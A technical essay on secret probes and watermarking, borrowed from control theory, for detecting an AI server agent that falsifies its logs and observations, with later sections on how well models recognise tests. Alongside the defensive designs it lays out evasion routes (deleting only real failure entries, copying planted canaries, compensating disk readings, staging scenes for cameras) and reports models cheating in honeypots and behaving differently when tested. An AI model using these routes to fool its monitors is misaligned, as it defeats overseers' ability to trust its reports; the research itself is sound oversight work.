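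Smith's general version covers linear plants with any number of sensors and actuators. The attacker needs only a model of the plant, whereas Teixeira and colleagues assume that a covert attacker needs full knowledge of the plant, the controller and the alarm system. Smith's result holds even if the controller is nonlinear or changes over time. Smith states that "probing signals" can't reveal the attacker.

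Smith simulated the attack on two irrigation canals, 2 and 4 kilometres long, with a remote controller that sets the sluice gates. After fifty minutes, the attacker lowered the water in the first canal to 10 centimetres below its reported level. The attacker maintained that gap when the operator later raised the target level by 30 centimetres and during a disturbance in the flow. The only visible trace was a 3-centimetre deviation in the second canal's reported level, which lasted ten minutes after the attack began. The simulation had no sensor noise, and Smith argues that ordinary noise would have hidden the deviation.

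Later work hasn't found a way around the result. The review *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (Anand, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) calls covert attacks "provably undetectable" when the attacker knows the system fully and can change both commands and readings. *Stealthy Cyber-Attacks on Vehicle Lateral Dynamics* (2026) applies the attack to a car's sideways motion and concludes that it effectively gives the attacker complete control. One of the car's sensors responds nonlinearly, and faking its readings requires a more detailed model.

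### When the attacker's model is slightly wrong

The cancellation is exact only if the attacker's model is. Suppose the attacker believes that a is 0.85 when it is really 0.9. Its estimate of the drift, d̂, settles at 6.7 instead of 10. Repeating the substitution with the wrong value, â, leaves an extra term in the residual of Test 1:

w + (a − â) d̂

Here the extra term is 0.05 × 6.7, or about 0.33. The average squared residual rises only from 1 to 1.11, so the daily variance test would raise an alarm on about 7% of days. But the extra term also shifts the average residual to about 0.33, while the average of 288 honest residuals is typically within about 0.06 of zero. An operator who checks the average as well as the variance would almost certainly catch this attacker within a day.

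The probe doesn't help with that detection, because e doesn't appear in the extra term. The operator's advantage over a covert attacker is knowing the plant better. Smith suggests that the attack works in practice if the model error is within the margin the controller was designed to tolerate. That may overstate how well the attack works, because a controller can tolerate an error that shows up clearly in a day's average.

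### Learning the plant from its signals

The survey *Intelligent Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems and Critical Infrastructures* (2025) points out that Smith doesn't explain how the attacker would get its model. Later papers add a learning step. In *Learning-based Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Khojasteh, Khina and colleagues (2018) analyse an attacker that first watches the commands and the state without interfering. It then takes over both channels, sends the plant destructive commands, and feeds the controller a simulation based on what it has learned.

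This simulation passes where a malicious sensor's would fail, because the attacker can read the commands. Any secret change the controller adds is part of the command, so the simulated plant responds to it. Khojasteh and colleagues therefore say that earlier watermarks work only if the attacker has no access to the control signals. The residual contains only the attacker's simulated noise plus the product of its error in a and the simulated state.

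That error shrinks quickly as the attacker collects readings. For a standard estimate of a, the typical error is the disturbance's standard deviation divided by the square root of the product of the number of readings and the state's variance. If the disturbance has variance 1 and the state has variance 1.25, the error is about 0.05 after a day of five-minute readings and about 0.01 after a month. An attacker who had watched for a day and then started the simulation would raise the average in Test 1 from 1 to about 1.003, far below the threshold of 1.25. A covert attacker who had watched for a month would leave a lean of about 0.09 in the residuals. The operator would need about two weeks of readings to see that lean as clearly as a lean of 0.33 shows after one day.

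Khojasteh and colleagues respond by adding a signal that makes the plant harder to learn. They prove that a suitable signal lowers the attacker's chance of deceiving the controller. An ordinary probe may not be suitable, because it makes the state vary more, which makes the parameter *a* easier to estimate by the formula above. The defense assumes that the controller knows the plant perfectly and the attacker doesn't. They justify this by saying that the controller has had much longer to learn, but a patient attacker can catch up.

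*Iterative Behavioral Identification for Covert Misappropriation Attacks* (Mattos, Bhaya and colleagues, 2026) combines learning with the covert attack. The attacker starts with no model and only intercepted signals. It adds small test signals, keeps them below the alarm threshold while it learns, and then takes over. The paper demonstrates this on a simulated motor without noise, which gives little indication of how long the attack would take in a real plant.

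### Inferring the probe

A related attacker learns how the probe affects the readings and tries to imitate that effect. *Security of Cyber-Physical Systems. From Theory to Testbeds and Validation* describes SCADA experiments in which Rubio-Hernan, Rodolfo-Mejias and Garcia-Alfaro tested this attack on a small Lego car, whose controller adjusted its speed according to its distance from an obstacle. They compared two kinds of attacker, both able to intercept all the traffic.

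The weaker attacker fits a filter that turns past signals into plausible readings, without working out the car's equations. Continually changing the probe's statistics makes that filter outdated. The stronger attacker estimates the parameters of the car's equations. Those parameters stay the same when the probe changes, so a changing probe does little to stop this attacker.

If the attacker can read only some of the commands, the operator can put the probe in the others. *A Bernoulli-Gaussian Physical Watermark for Detecting Integrity Attacks in Control Systems* mentions earlier watermarks designed for attackers who know the model and have access to a subset of the inputs. Such a design works only if the operator knows which commands are still private and those commands visibly affect the readings.

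### Changing the plant in secret

Changing the probe leaves the attacker's model of the plant accurate, but the operator can also change the plant itself, which engineers call moving target defence. Suppose the attacker from the first example has pushed the plant 10 units off course, and the operator secretly changes the plant's parameter *a* from 0.9 to 0.85. The attacker still calculates the drift with 0.9, which biases the residuals by 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, and this becomes noticeable within half a day. At the learning rate above, the attacker needs about a day of new readings to estimate the new value to within 0.05, so the operator has to change the plant again before then.

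Porter and colleagues distinguish three forms of this defence:

- Switching between redundant sensors works well if the attacker controls only a few of them. Otherwise it performs much like a passive check.
- Changing the control rule can expose most attacks, in their assessment, but not zero-dynamics attacks. It can't expose a perfect covert attack either, since Smith's result holds for any controller.
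- Changing the plant's own behaviour can expose every kind of attack they consider.

The last form assumes that the plant can be changed, which is hard to arrange for a canal or a tank of fixed size. Some designs instead attach to the plant an extra system whose behaviour varies secretly. According to Porter and colleagues, these assume that the plant's state is securely available at the plant itself, so they don't suit a plant that depends on vulnerable sensors elsewhere on the network. In either case, the operator has to keep the changes secret and know their effects precisely. Moving target defence doesn't have to replace probing, and *Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems* (2026) develops both in one mathematical framework.

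### Marking or encrypting the readings

A covert attacker has to subtract exactly the right amount from each reading. The operator can make that harder with multiplicative watermarking, which Anand and colleagues review. A secret filter alters the sensor's output, and the controller reverses the change when the reading arrives.

Suppose the filter doubles every reading. The attacker subtracts a drift of 10 from a signal of 2x, and the controller halves the result and gets x − 5, so half of the attack's effect reaches the controller and the alarm. An attacker could soon work out a fixed factor by watching the signal, so real designs use filters with memory, and some switch between filters.

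Encryption can similarly turn a covert attacker back into one that a probe can catch. *A Bernoulli-Gaussian Physical Watermark* explains that an attacker that knows the encryption key but not the decryption key can still send invented readings. But it can't read x, so it can't calculate x − d and has to rely on those invented readings. If it can't read the commands either, the readings won't contain the current probe.

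Both replies assume that the attacker sits between the sensor and the controller. An attacker that controls the sensor can subtract the drift first. Smith's attacker could also physically interfere with the sensor, which protecting the network would not stop.

### Disturbances that never reach a sensor

Some attackers don't need to falsify the readings. In a zero-dynamics attack, the attacker sends a sequence of commands whose effects on the readings cancel out.

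Suppose a command of 1 raises a plant's reading by 1 at the next step, lowers it by 2 at the step after that, and then has no further effect. The attacker adds 0.01 to the first command, 0.02 to the second, 0.04 to the third, and keeps doubling. From the second command on, the rise from each addition cancels the fall from the one before. The attack therefore changes only one reading, by 0.01, which noise hides. By the eleventh command the attacker is adding more than 10, and the effect on the part of the plant that no sensor measures has grown too.

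The sensors report accurately throughout, and the probe affects their readings as usual, so dynamic watermarking is "unable to detect zero-dynamics attacks", according to Porter and colleagues. The attack requires exact knowledge of the plant, control of the right actuators, and a plant with a hidden sequence that grows. If the sequence shrinks, the attack dies out and does little harm.

Teixeira and colleagues tested the attack on their four tanks, arranged so that a growing sequence existed. The attacker took over both pumps about 30 seconds into the experiment, and one tank was empty 25 seconds later. A pump then reached its limit, the plant stopped behaving linearly, and the alarm went off. Physical limits could eventually expose a covert attack too, because a tank can't drain below empty and a pump can't exceed its maximum, but the damage may be done by then.

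If uncompromised sensors measure every variable in the plant, no harmful sequence can stay hidden. Anand and colleagues also report that adding sensors, even unprotected ones, can increase the number of components an attacker has to take over.

A probe can also fail because it doesn't affect the reading that the attacker falsifies. If a plant has two unconnected tanks and the operator varies the heater in only one, an accurate thermometer in the other won't respond to the probe, so the operator can't detect a fake one by its lack of response. Hespanhol and colleagues' theorem requires the probe to affect at least one reading. This is enough against the attacker in their theorem, who falsifies all sensors in the same proportion, but not against one who falsifies only a sensor that the probe doesn't affect.

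Even when a reading responds to the probe, the response may be too weak to reveal an attack. Yaghooti and colleagues show that taking readings more often improves control but can make replay harder to detect, because each reading then contains more measurement noise relative to the probe's effect. As the interval between readings approaches zero, the chi-squared test loses all its power against replay. Very long intervals also weaken detection because control gets worse, so the operator has to look for the best interval in between.

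### A sensor the attacker can't touch

A covert attack fails as soon as one untampered reading shows the drift. In the first example, a protected thermometer's reading would differ from the reported temperature by up to 10 units, and the operator could see this without a probe or statistical test.

A protected sensor can reveal an attack only if it is placed where the attack changes its readings. In another of Teixeira and colleagues' experiments, the attacker drained an upper tank while replaying old readings from one of the two sensors. The other sensor gave true readings throughout, but the upper tank emptied without triggering an alarm because the missing water would have flowed only into the tank whose readings the attacker was replaying.

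Protected sensors can also limit the damage directly. Anand and colleagues describe a second, local controller that uses only these sensors. It adds its commands to those of the main controller, and under certain conditions it provably keeps the plant within safe limits, whatever arrives over the network. The guarantee assumes that the attacker can't access the local controller, its sensors or their connection to the plant.

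Das, Dey and Chatterjee (2023), in *On the detection of the presence of malicious components in cyber-physical systems*, study when an operator can detect malicious actuators, assuming that all sensors are honest. Even with honest sensors, they exclude the case in which every actuator is malicious and the attackers can see all states and commands, because such attackers "can potentially hide forever". For the remaining cases, they prove that a perfect detector exists under certain conditions, but it needs infinitely long records and they don't provide a practical method for building one.

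### Conditions for a useful probe

Whether a probe can expose false readings depends on three conditions:

1. **The probe is secret.** Someone honest has to add it to the plant's inputs, and the attacker must not be able to read or infer it before the false reading is due.
2. **The defender can predict its effect.** This requires a good model of the plant and a probe that visibly affects the readings under test.
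3. **The attacker can't both act on the plant and rewrite every reading that would show the result.** An attacker who can do both, as the server agent could, has to be kept from knowing how the plant behaves, or the defender needs an honest reading from somewhere else.

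## What would a secret probe look like for an AI agent's logs and observations?

A probe for an AI agent would be something the overseer secretly adds to the agent's surroundings and expects an honest record to show. It could be a random number, a fake login attempt, an extra file on a disk or a flicker in a room's lighting. It shouldn't pass through the agent's own commands, because Satchidanandan and Kumar's theorem assumes the actuators are honest, and here the agent does their job.

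The rest of the control loop carries over to the server agent unevenly:

| Control loop | Overseeing the server agent | How good is the match? |
|---|---|---|
| Plant | The server, its disks and files, and the outside services it uses | Good for disk space and transfer times, poor for text, which can contain anything |
| Actuator | The agent, acting through its tools | Breaks: the agent may be dishonest |
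| Controller | The model that decides the agent's next step | Breaks: the engineer doesn't choose the commands |
| Sensor | Tool outputs, log entries and the disk monitor | Partial: the agent can falsify some or all of them |
| Probe | A random number, a planted event or a small change to the environment | Good, if something other than the agent inserts it |
| Natural disturbance | Customers' activity and software faults | Partial: it makes timings noisy but doesn't blur a line of text |
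| Model of the plant | A rule for what an honest record contains after each probe | Exact for a number that must come back, rough for most other things |
| Residual | Missing events, wrong numbers and unlikely frequencies | Good: the engineer can count them |

The plant's random movements hide the probe from a malicious thermometer, but an agent that opens a log file can read every line exactly. So the engineer has to hide the probe some other way, such as by making it look like ordinary activity or putting it where the agent can't look.

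### Random choices and reported outcomes

Much of what an agent reports is one of a few possibilities, such as whether a backup succeeded or failed. The usual mathematical model for this is the Markov decision process, which has a finite list of states, a finite list of actions, and a table of probabilities for the next state given the current state and action. *Dynamic Watermarking for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Tang, Song and Gupta, 2025) develops a watermarking algorithm for such processes, derives bounds on the time between false alarms and on the detection delay, and demonstrates the algorithm on a spoofing attack in a sensor network.

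Random choices can replace random noise. Suppose the company keeps copies of its files with two outside storage services. Transfers to service A finish within a minute 90% of the time, and transfers to service B 50% of the time. For each file, a program on the engineer's own computer secretly picks a service at random and sends the file there. The agent learns only whether the transfer finished within a minute, and records the result.

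| What the agent reports | On time overall | On time for A | On time for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 70% | 90% | 50% |
| Invented results at a realistic rate | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Last week's results | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| "On time" for every transfer | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The overall rate exposes only the crudest lie. The separate rates expose all of them, and they also rule out subtler ones. Suppose the agent reports "on time" with probability α when the transfer really was on time and with probability β when it was late. To produce the right frequencies, it needs

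0.9α + 0.1β = 0.9

0.5α + 0.5β = 0.5

The only solution is α = 1 and β = 0, which is the truth. An engineer who checked only the overall rate would have a single equation, 0.7α + 0.3β = 0.7, and an agent that ignored the real results could satisfy it by setting both probabilities to 0.7. (This covers only agents that apply the same rule to every transfer.)

With 100 transfers, 50 to each service in a secret order, the on-time rates for A and B should differ by about 40 percentage points if the agent reports honestly and by about zero if it invented the reports. If the engineer raises an alarm whenever the difference is 20 points or less, the false-alarm and miss rates are both about 1%.

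Das and colleagues, who study malicious actuators in settings that include Markov decision processes, show when an error-free test for an attack exists. Their condition uses the probability of the record so far if every component is honest, divided by its probability under the attack. If every record possible in honest operation is also possible under the attack, an error-free test exists exactly when this ratio is certain to shrink to zero on attacked records. In the storage example, invented results shrink the ratio by about 11% per transfer on average, so after 100 transfers it is typically around 1 in 130,000.

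For their results on secret random signals, Das and colleagues also require that each part of the system be directly or indirectly influenced by at least one honest actuator. On the server, something the engineer trusts would have to be able to disturb each part that the agent might tamper with.

The storage test fails if the agent finds out which service received each file, because it can then invent results at 90% and 50%. In *Detection of Man-in-the-Middle Attacks in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Rani and Franceschetti similarly conclude that a different detector can guarantee reliable detection without false alarms only if the defender has what they call an "informational advantage".

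The probe can also miss disobedience if the agent makes the transfers itself. *Covert Adversarial Actuators in Finite MDPs* (Santi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies an actuator that receives instructions and may disobey them, while the controller sees only the resulting states. The paper establishes conditions under which the actuator can work against the controller indefinitely without being detected. For example, if the engineer tells the agent to encrypt every file before sending it and the agent doesn't, the transfers may take just as long as before. The frequencies then come out right, even though the storage company can read every file.

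### A number that each source must return

The simplest design gives every source of data its own nonce to send back:

1. Each morning, the engineer's computer draws a different random number for each source, such as the disk monitor, the database and the storage services.
2. Each source returns its number with its current reading, under its own signature.
3. The engineer's computer checks the signature, the number and the time the reply took.

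This detects replayed replies and sources that have stopped answering, but not a false reading that the agent supplies before the source signs it.

Checking a nonce is also easy to get wrong. *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (2026) tested software that checks signed reports on the state of a computer, in this case one running an AI agent. The reports came from a software version of a TPM, a security chip that measures and signs what a machine is running. The checking software verified the signature and measurements but never compared the nonce with the one issued for the session, so it accepted an exact copy of an old report as current. After a patch, it accepted the same report in its original session and rejected it in a later one.

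*AEX* (2026) proposes signed records of calls to AI models. The customer can add a nonce to each request, but this is optional, to stay compatible with older software. An overseer therefore has to check whether a record contains a nonce, and also needs a time limit or some other rule to detect replay.

The engineer can learn more from the random number by sending it through the work itself. Before the nightly backup, a program could write ten random numbers into the customer database at random places, then look for them in the copy the next morning. A script that only prints "backup complete" would fail this check. A backup that stopped halfway would fail it 99.9% of the time, since the chance that all ten numbers are in the saved half is 1 in 1,024. This resembles watermarking a physical plant more closely than a signed reply does, because the numbers reach the engineer only if the backup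 copied them. An agent that recognised the ten entries could still pass the check by copying only those.

### Planted events

A planted event is something the overseer causes on purpose and then looks for in the record. On the server it could work like this:

1. A program on the engineer's computer picks ten random times during the day and an ordinary event for each, such as a login attempt with a wrong password or a request for a page that doesn't exist.
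2. It carries out the ten events from outside, as a customer or a careless visitor might, and keeps the list.
3. The server handles and logs them along with the day's 1,000 real events.
4. The next morning, the program looks for all ten in the log and compares their details.

An agent that deletes log entries will sometimes delete a planted one. If it drops a share d of all events at random, and there are k planted events, the chance that at least one of them goes missing is

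1 − (1 − d)ᵏ

| Share of events dropped | Caught in one day (10 planted) | Caught within five days (50 planted) | Planted events needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89% | over 99.9% | 14 |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | 59 |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 2,995 |

The number of real events doesn't appear in the formula, so ten planted events work as well among a million real ones as among a thousand, provided the agent deletes the same share of events. Planted events also expose a replayed log, because a copy of Tuesday's log won't contain the failed logins planted on Wednesday. They don't expose invented entries, because adding an entry leaves the planted ones in place.

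But an agent with something to hide has no reason to delete events at random. Even if it did pick one of the day's 1,010 events at random, the chance of deleting one of the ten planted events would be only about 1%. An agent that wants to hide the error message from a real failed backup will delete that message and leave all ten planted events in place.

The engineer can improve the odds by planting the kind of event that an agent would want to hide. Suppose the engineer secretly fills the disk on three nights a month so that the backup fails, and the backup fails by itself on one other night. An agent that hides one of the four failures without knowing which were planted has a 75% chance of hiding a planted one. The company loses three backups a month this way. The method also doesn't work for anything the agent did deliberately, because the agent knows that the engineer didn't plant it.

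Planted events can also go missing by accident, as tool calls did in Dai and colleagues' runs of SWE-agent. If a server's logging software loses 0.5% of events, at least one of the ten planted events will be missing on about 5% of days, or about once every three weeks. The engineer could react only when two or more are missing in a day, which would cut false alarms to about one every two and a half years. But the chance of catching the agent that drops 5% of events would fall from 40% a day to 9%.

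Researchers have already planted content for AI agents to read, although for a different purpose. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to identify which customer of an AI company is responsible for an agent that is causing harm. An investigator puts a distinctive signal, called a canary, into something the agent will read, such as an unusual reference number in a support message. The company that hosts the model then searches its logs for that signal within a narrow period. This worked almost perfectly when operators weren't trying to evade the search.

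An operator who wants to evade detection can rewrite incoming text before the model sees it, which destroys a canary that relies on exact text, such as a reference number. Chocron and colleagues therefore also tested canaries based on meaning, such as an unusual combination of topic and tone in a phone call. The agent needs this information for its task, so filtering it out makes the agent worse at its job.

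The engineer could apply this idea by planting events that require a response, such as a customer's request to restore a particular file. Deleting the request from the log wouldn't hide it, because the engineer, posing as the customer, would notice if no file arrived. However, the canary study assumes that the hosting company's logs are accurate. It shows that planted content reliably reaches a log that the agent's operator can't edit, but not what would happen if the agent could edit the log.

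### Small changes to the environment

The design closest to watermarking a plant makes small random changes to something the agent's reports should reflect. Suppose that each night a program outside the agent's control flips a coin to decide whether to add a 4-gigabyte file to the backup disk. The disk monitor's reading of free space should drop by 4 gigabytes more on nights when the program adds the file.

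Customers' activity also changes the free space unpredictably, typically by 2 gigabytes. The engineer can still detect the effect of the coin tosses with the correlation test used for plants. After 30 nights, a threshold halfway between the values expected from real and invented readings gives about 0.3% false alarms and 2.6% misses. The test uses some disk space and takes a month, though more frequent changes would shorten the wait.

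This catches an agent that replays old readings or makes up new ones without checking the disk. But an agent with administrator rights could check the disk. It could also use disk space for its own purposes, measure the true free space, and add back the amount it had used. The readings would still respond to every coin toss, so the probe would miss this covert attack. This kind of change is more useful where the agent can't observe it directly.

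When the overseer relies on video, for instance to watch a robot, the lighting may be a place to hide a secret probe. In *Noise-Coded Illumination*, Michael, Hao and colleagues (2025) add a secret random flicker to a room's lamps, so that any camera in the room records it. They designed the method to expose doctored videos of speeches and interviews, and it works without control over the cameras.

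For one point in a still scene, the brightness in the video at time t is

y(t) = (l + c(t)) r + n(t)

Here l is the lamp's normal brightness, c is the secret flicker, r is the share of the light that reaches the camera from that point, and n is noise. The analyst multiplies y by c, averages over the clip, and divides by the average of c². The steady light and the noise cancel out because they are unrelated to the flicker, which leaves r. Repeating this for every pixel produces a picture of the scene as lit by the flickering lamp alone. An object pasted into the video usually appears black, since the lamp never shone on it.

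The flicker's pattern keeps changing, so it also shows when each moment of the video was recorded. In a staged television interview, Michael and colleagues spliced in answers from an earlier sound check. The recovered timing showed that the interviewee had given the answers before the interviewer asked the questions. The same check should expose an old recording presented as live.

They tried the method in nine real settings, including a public event where an audience of over 100 people didn't notice the flicker. A suitable lamp costs less than 50 dollars and needs a small modification, but an ordinary computer screen works as is. In most experiments, they analysed 450 frames at a time, or 15 seconds of video at 30 frames a second.

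Constant movement makes the results less reliable, and strong sunlight can hide the flicker except in the shade. A forger can also recolour things almost undetectably, because multiplying a pixel's brightness by some number g gives g(l + c)r, exactly what a surface that reflects g times as much light would produce. The forger could therefore change the markings on a box, but not remove the box.

Michael and colleagues also tested several attacks by forgers who knew about the flicker and tried to estimate it from the video. These attacks tended to leave visible traces, but the researchers don't rule out better ones. An agent that controlled a robot's camera could try the same thing on live images, leading to a race like the one between PyCRA and its spoofers. The agent could also leave the video unaltered and arrange the room misleadingly, since the lamp's flicker would still appear in video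 of a staged scene.

*Towards Imperceptible Watermarking Via Environment Illumination for Consumer Cameras* (2025) describes a watermark that changes the colour of the light instead of its brightness. LED lamps switch 15 times a second between two mixtures of colours that look like the same white to people but not to a camera. This can reveal that a video wasn't filmed where someone claims. Regular switching is less effective against replay, because yesterday's video from the same room contains the same pattern.

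### A secret inside the monitored object

In a well-known thought experiment in AI safety, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and its owners can see the diamond only through a camera. The system might let a thief take the diamond and show the camera a picture of it. In an online discussion of the problem, one participant suggested giving the diamond itself a secret:

1. The owners attach a tag that runs on the light falling on it and contains a cryptographic key.
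2. A laser shines a stream of random challenges into the room.
3. The tag answers each challenge with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that it has the key without revealing anything about the key.
4. A high-speed camera picks up the answers, and the owners check them.

A picture of the diamond can't answer new challenges. To fool the camera, the AI system would have to extract the key from the tag or connect the tag to its own fake video, and do so between two frames. The participant thought this could be extremely hard, though not physically impossible.

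The respondent agreed that cryptography would help a great deal against a system that intercepts the camera's signal, but identified the tag as the weak point. The owners care about the diamond, but the proof covers only the key. To keep the key with the diamond, the tag has to destroy the key when someone tampers with it, which requires sensors that can recognise tampering. The owners are then relying on sensors again, and an AI system might be able to fool those too. The respondent also wanted a solution to AI safety that didn't come down to making sensors harder to fool, and the original participant was unsure whether the cryptographic approach would extend beyond objects in vaults.

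If the camera takes 10,000 frames a second, light travels 30 kilometres between frames, so someone could also move the tag up to 15 kilometres away and, in principle, relay its answers back on time. To detect this, the owners would have to time the answers much more precisely than the frames allow.

The server has a similar weakness. The engineer could ask for a hash of a randomly chosen part of the backup combined with a fresh number, and only someone with access to that part of the data could answer. But the same data is also in the live customer database, so the agent could compute every answer from there even if the backup disk were empty. The engineer needs to know that there is a second copy, and the answers only prove that the data exists somewhere. The engineer could avoid this by querying the backup disk directly, without going through the agent's server.

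### Which designs have been tested on AI agents?

| Design | What it can expose | Closest test |
|---|---|---|
| Returned number | Replayed replies and silent sources | A replayed report on the computer running an agent |
| Planted events | Widespread deletion and replayed logs | Canaries that trace agents to their owners |
| Small changes to the environment | Replayed and invented readings | A simulated robot with a camera, and room lighting for doctored video |
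| Secret inside the object | Replacement of the object with an image | None: a thought experiment |

In the robot simulation, Parameshwaran and colleagues used a neural network as the controller, so an AI system chose the movements. But the secret probe was meant to protect this network from false images supplied by an outsider. They assumed that the controller was honest and that the robot's measurements of its own joints were correct. A probe for overseeing an AI agent would have to work without the first assumption and probably without the second.

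*Verifiability-First Agents* (Gupta, 2025) tested a challenge and response on language-model agents in 150 runs. The system signs a receipt for every tool call, as *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) also proposes, and smaller programs check for suspicious actions. When they find one, the system asks the agent to explain it. The challenge isn't secret, and a dishonest agent can answer it with a plausible story. The results are also hard to rely on, because the text gives a false alarm rate below 7% and the results table gives 9%.

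"Watermarking for AI agents" usually refers to hiding a statistical pattern in an agent's choices of action, so that its developer can later prove where the agent came from. *Sequential Behavioral Watermarking for LLM Agents* (2026) reviews these methods. They use the same kind of statistics as a secret probe, but they identify the agent rather than check whether its reports are true.

No published experiment appears to have tested whether a language-model agent's record responds when an overseer secretly disturbs the agent's environment. A basic version wouldn't be difficult to run. Researchers could give an agent a server to maintain and a reason to falsify its logs, then measure how often each design detected falsification and how often it raised a false alarm.

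## Can an AI agent tell the probes from ordinary data?

An agent can often recognise a probe that resembles an ordinary safety test. When asked, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 recognised at least 98.9% of standard tests, but it suspected tests built from real past conversations no more often than it suspected real conversations. A probe that the agent recognises no longer tests it, so the engineer has to make probes convincing. Alternatively, the engineer can check random entries in the agent's finished record without planting anything.

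### Noise and text

A plant's random disturbances hide a watermark from a malicious sensor, however capable the sensor is, but nothing similar hides a planted login attempt. The server agent can see which address the attempt came from and whether that address has connected before. If the engineer poses as a customer and emails a request to restore a file, the agent can look up the customer's past orders and may notice that the email is unusually tidy. How well the event is hidden depends on the engineer's skill compared with the agent's.

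The agent may also know that such tests exist. The OpenAI agents worked out from a published paper that a scorer would probably read their transcripts. Cam (2026) proposes in *Models probably should not know so much about how we train* that AI companies remove details of specific tests and oversight methods from the text they train models on. Cam considers this technically feasible but says the case for it so far rests heavily on intuition and conceptual arguments.

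### How well do models recognise tests?

Researchers usually measure this ability by showing a model a transcript and asking whether it comes from a test or from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. It asked each model up to five questions, chosen to suit that model, about every transcript and averaged the answers.

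The main measure is the AUROC, which is the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect recognition scores 1. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 highest. The newest model did best in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, so later models would probably score higher.

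An earlier benchmark by Needham and colleagues (2025) covered nine models. Li and colleagues report its best scores as 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agents' transcripts. According to *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), the best of those models still did worse than a simple human baseline. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of American models within months.

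Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI found a much sharper separation in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They had GPT-5.2 respond in real ChatGPT conversations, standard tests and tests rebuilt from real conversations, then had fresh copies of GPT-5.2 classify the transcripts. A separate monitor checked whether the original model's written reasoning mentioned being in a test of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend.

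| Source of the transcripts | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentioned an alignment test |
|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% |
| Tests rebuilt from real conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% |
| Tests for scheming (covertly pursuing other goals) | 99.99% | 26.80% |
| Tests for reward hacking (scoring well by cheating) | 100% | 1.20% |
| SWE-Bench, a coding test | 100% | 0% |

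GPT-5.2 seems to have relied largely on obvious cues such as exam-style questions and requests for a file called solution.py. The coding tests were also easier to recognise because the real conversations they were compared with excluded traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. EvalDetectBench included real coding sessions, which may partly explain why scores on it were lower. An agent maintaining a server sees material more like those sessions than like ordinary chat.

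The figures in the right-hand column are far lower because a model rarely raises the question unprompted. But an agent that intends to falsify its record has a reason to ask, so the middle column is the safer guide for someone designing probes. Even those figures could be too low if a model hides what it knows. Li and colleagues point out that nobody has tested whether models answer such questions honestly.

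Some researchers examine the model's internal activity instead. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier applied to this activity could separate test prompts from real ones in all six models studied, with an AUROC above 0.7. Anthropic likewise found that Claude Sonnet 5's internal activity largely distinguishes tests from real use, but that this has had only modest effects on its behaviour so far.

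### Does behaviour change?

A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) finds that detection and behaviour can diverge substantially in open models. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six of their models did worse in safety tests than in comparable real work, the opposite of what one would expect if models behaved better when they thought they were being watched.

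Telling the agents that they were in a test made no significant difference to the results. Correct and incorrect descriptions of what the test measured shifted the results substantially, in opposite directions. This is a problem for planted events, because an agent that recognises a planted login attempt can easily guess that someone will look for it in the log.

One recent model seems to respond to the mention of a behaviour test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick experiment that put Anthropic's Claude Fable models into a honeypot, an environment with a planted opportunity to cheat. Adding one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%.

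Fable 5.2 also cheated in almost none of the other honeypots, but it cheated on an ordinary coding task whose scoring had exploitable flaws. An agent that behaved this way on a server would handle planted events correctly and falsify real ones. The evidence is thin, because the experiment took a couple of days and the comparison with ordinary work uses only one task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

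Laboratories' reports show that models often recognise when they are being tested, but seldom isolate how this affects their behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test by Apollo Research, which looks for deception in AI models. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But across Apollo's tests, Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples, and in 50.6% at the highest reasoning effort. Apollo therefore doesn't regard the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

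OpenAI has some evidence that awareness of being tested doesn't explain all of the improvement. It had both models redo the final step of 54,218 past coding tasks, and Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than the other model. Among tasks where neither model mentioned being tested, the reduction was about 57%. But this check covers only awareness that the models wrote down, and OpenAI warns in a separate post that a model's thinking about oversight may not remain readable in its written reasoning.

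Anthropic has tried to measure awareness of testing that a model doesn't put in writing. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses an audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 that used tools for reading the model's internal activity. Awareness of a test appeared to shape a substantive choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about whether those choices became better or worse. The direction of the effect is clearer in an experiment described in *Xeno-Interpretability*, where removing a model's reasoning about being tested could increase its covert actions.

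### What recognition does to planted events

Let r be the share of planted events that the agent recognises and reports honestly. Only the remaining share, 1 − r, still tests it. If the agent drops a share d of the events it takes to be real, the chance that at least one of k planted events goes missing falls to

1 − (1 − d)^((1 − r)k)

For an agent that drops 5% of events, with 50 planted over five days, the numbers are:

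| Share of planted events recognised | Planted events that still test the agent | Chance of detection | Planted events needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 92% | 59 |
| 50% | 25 | 72% | 118 |
| 80% | 10 | 40% | 295 |
| 90% | 5 | 23% | 590 |
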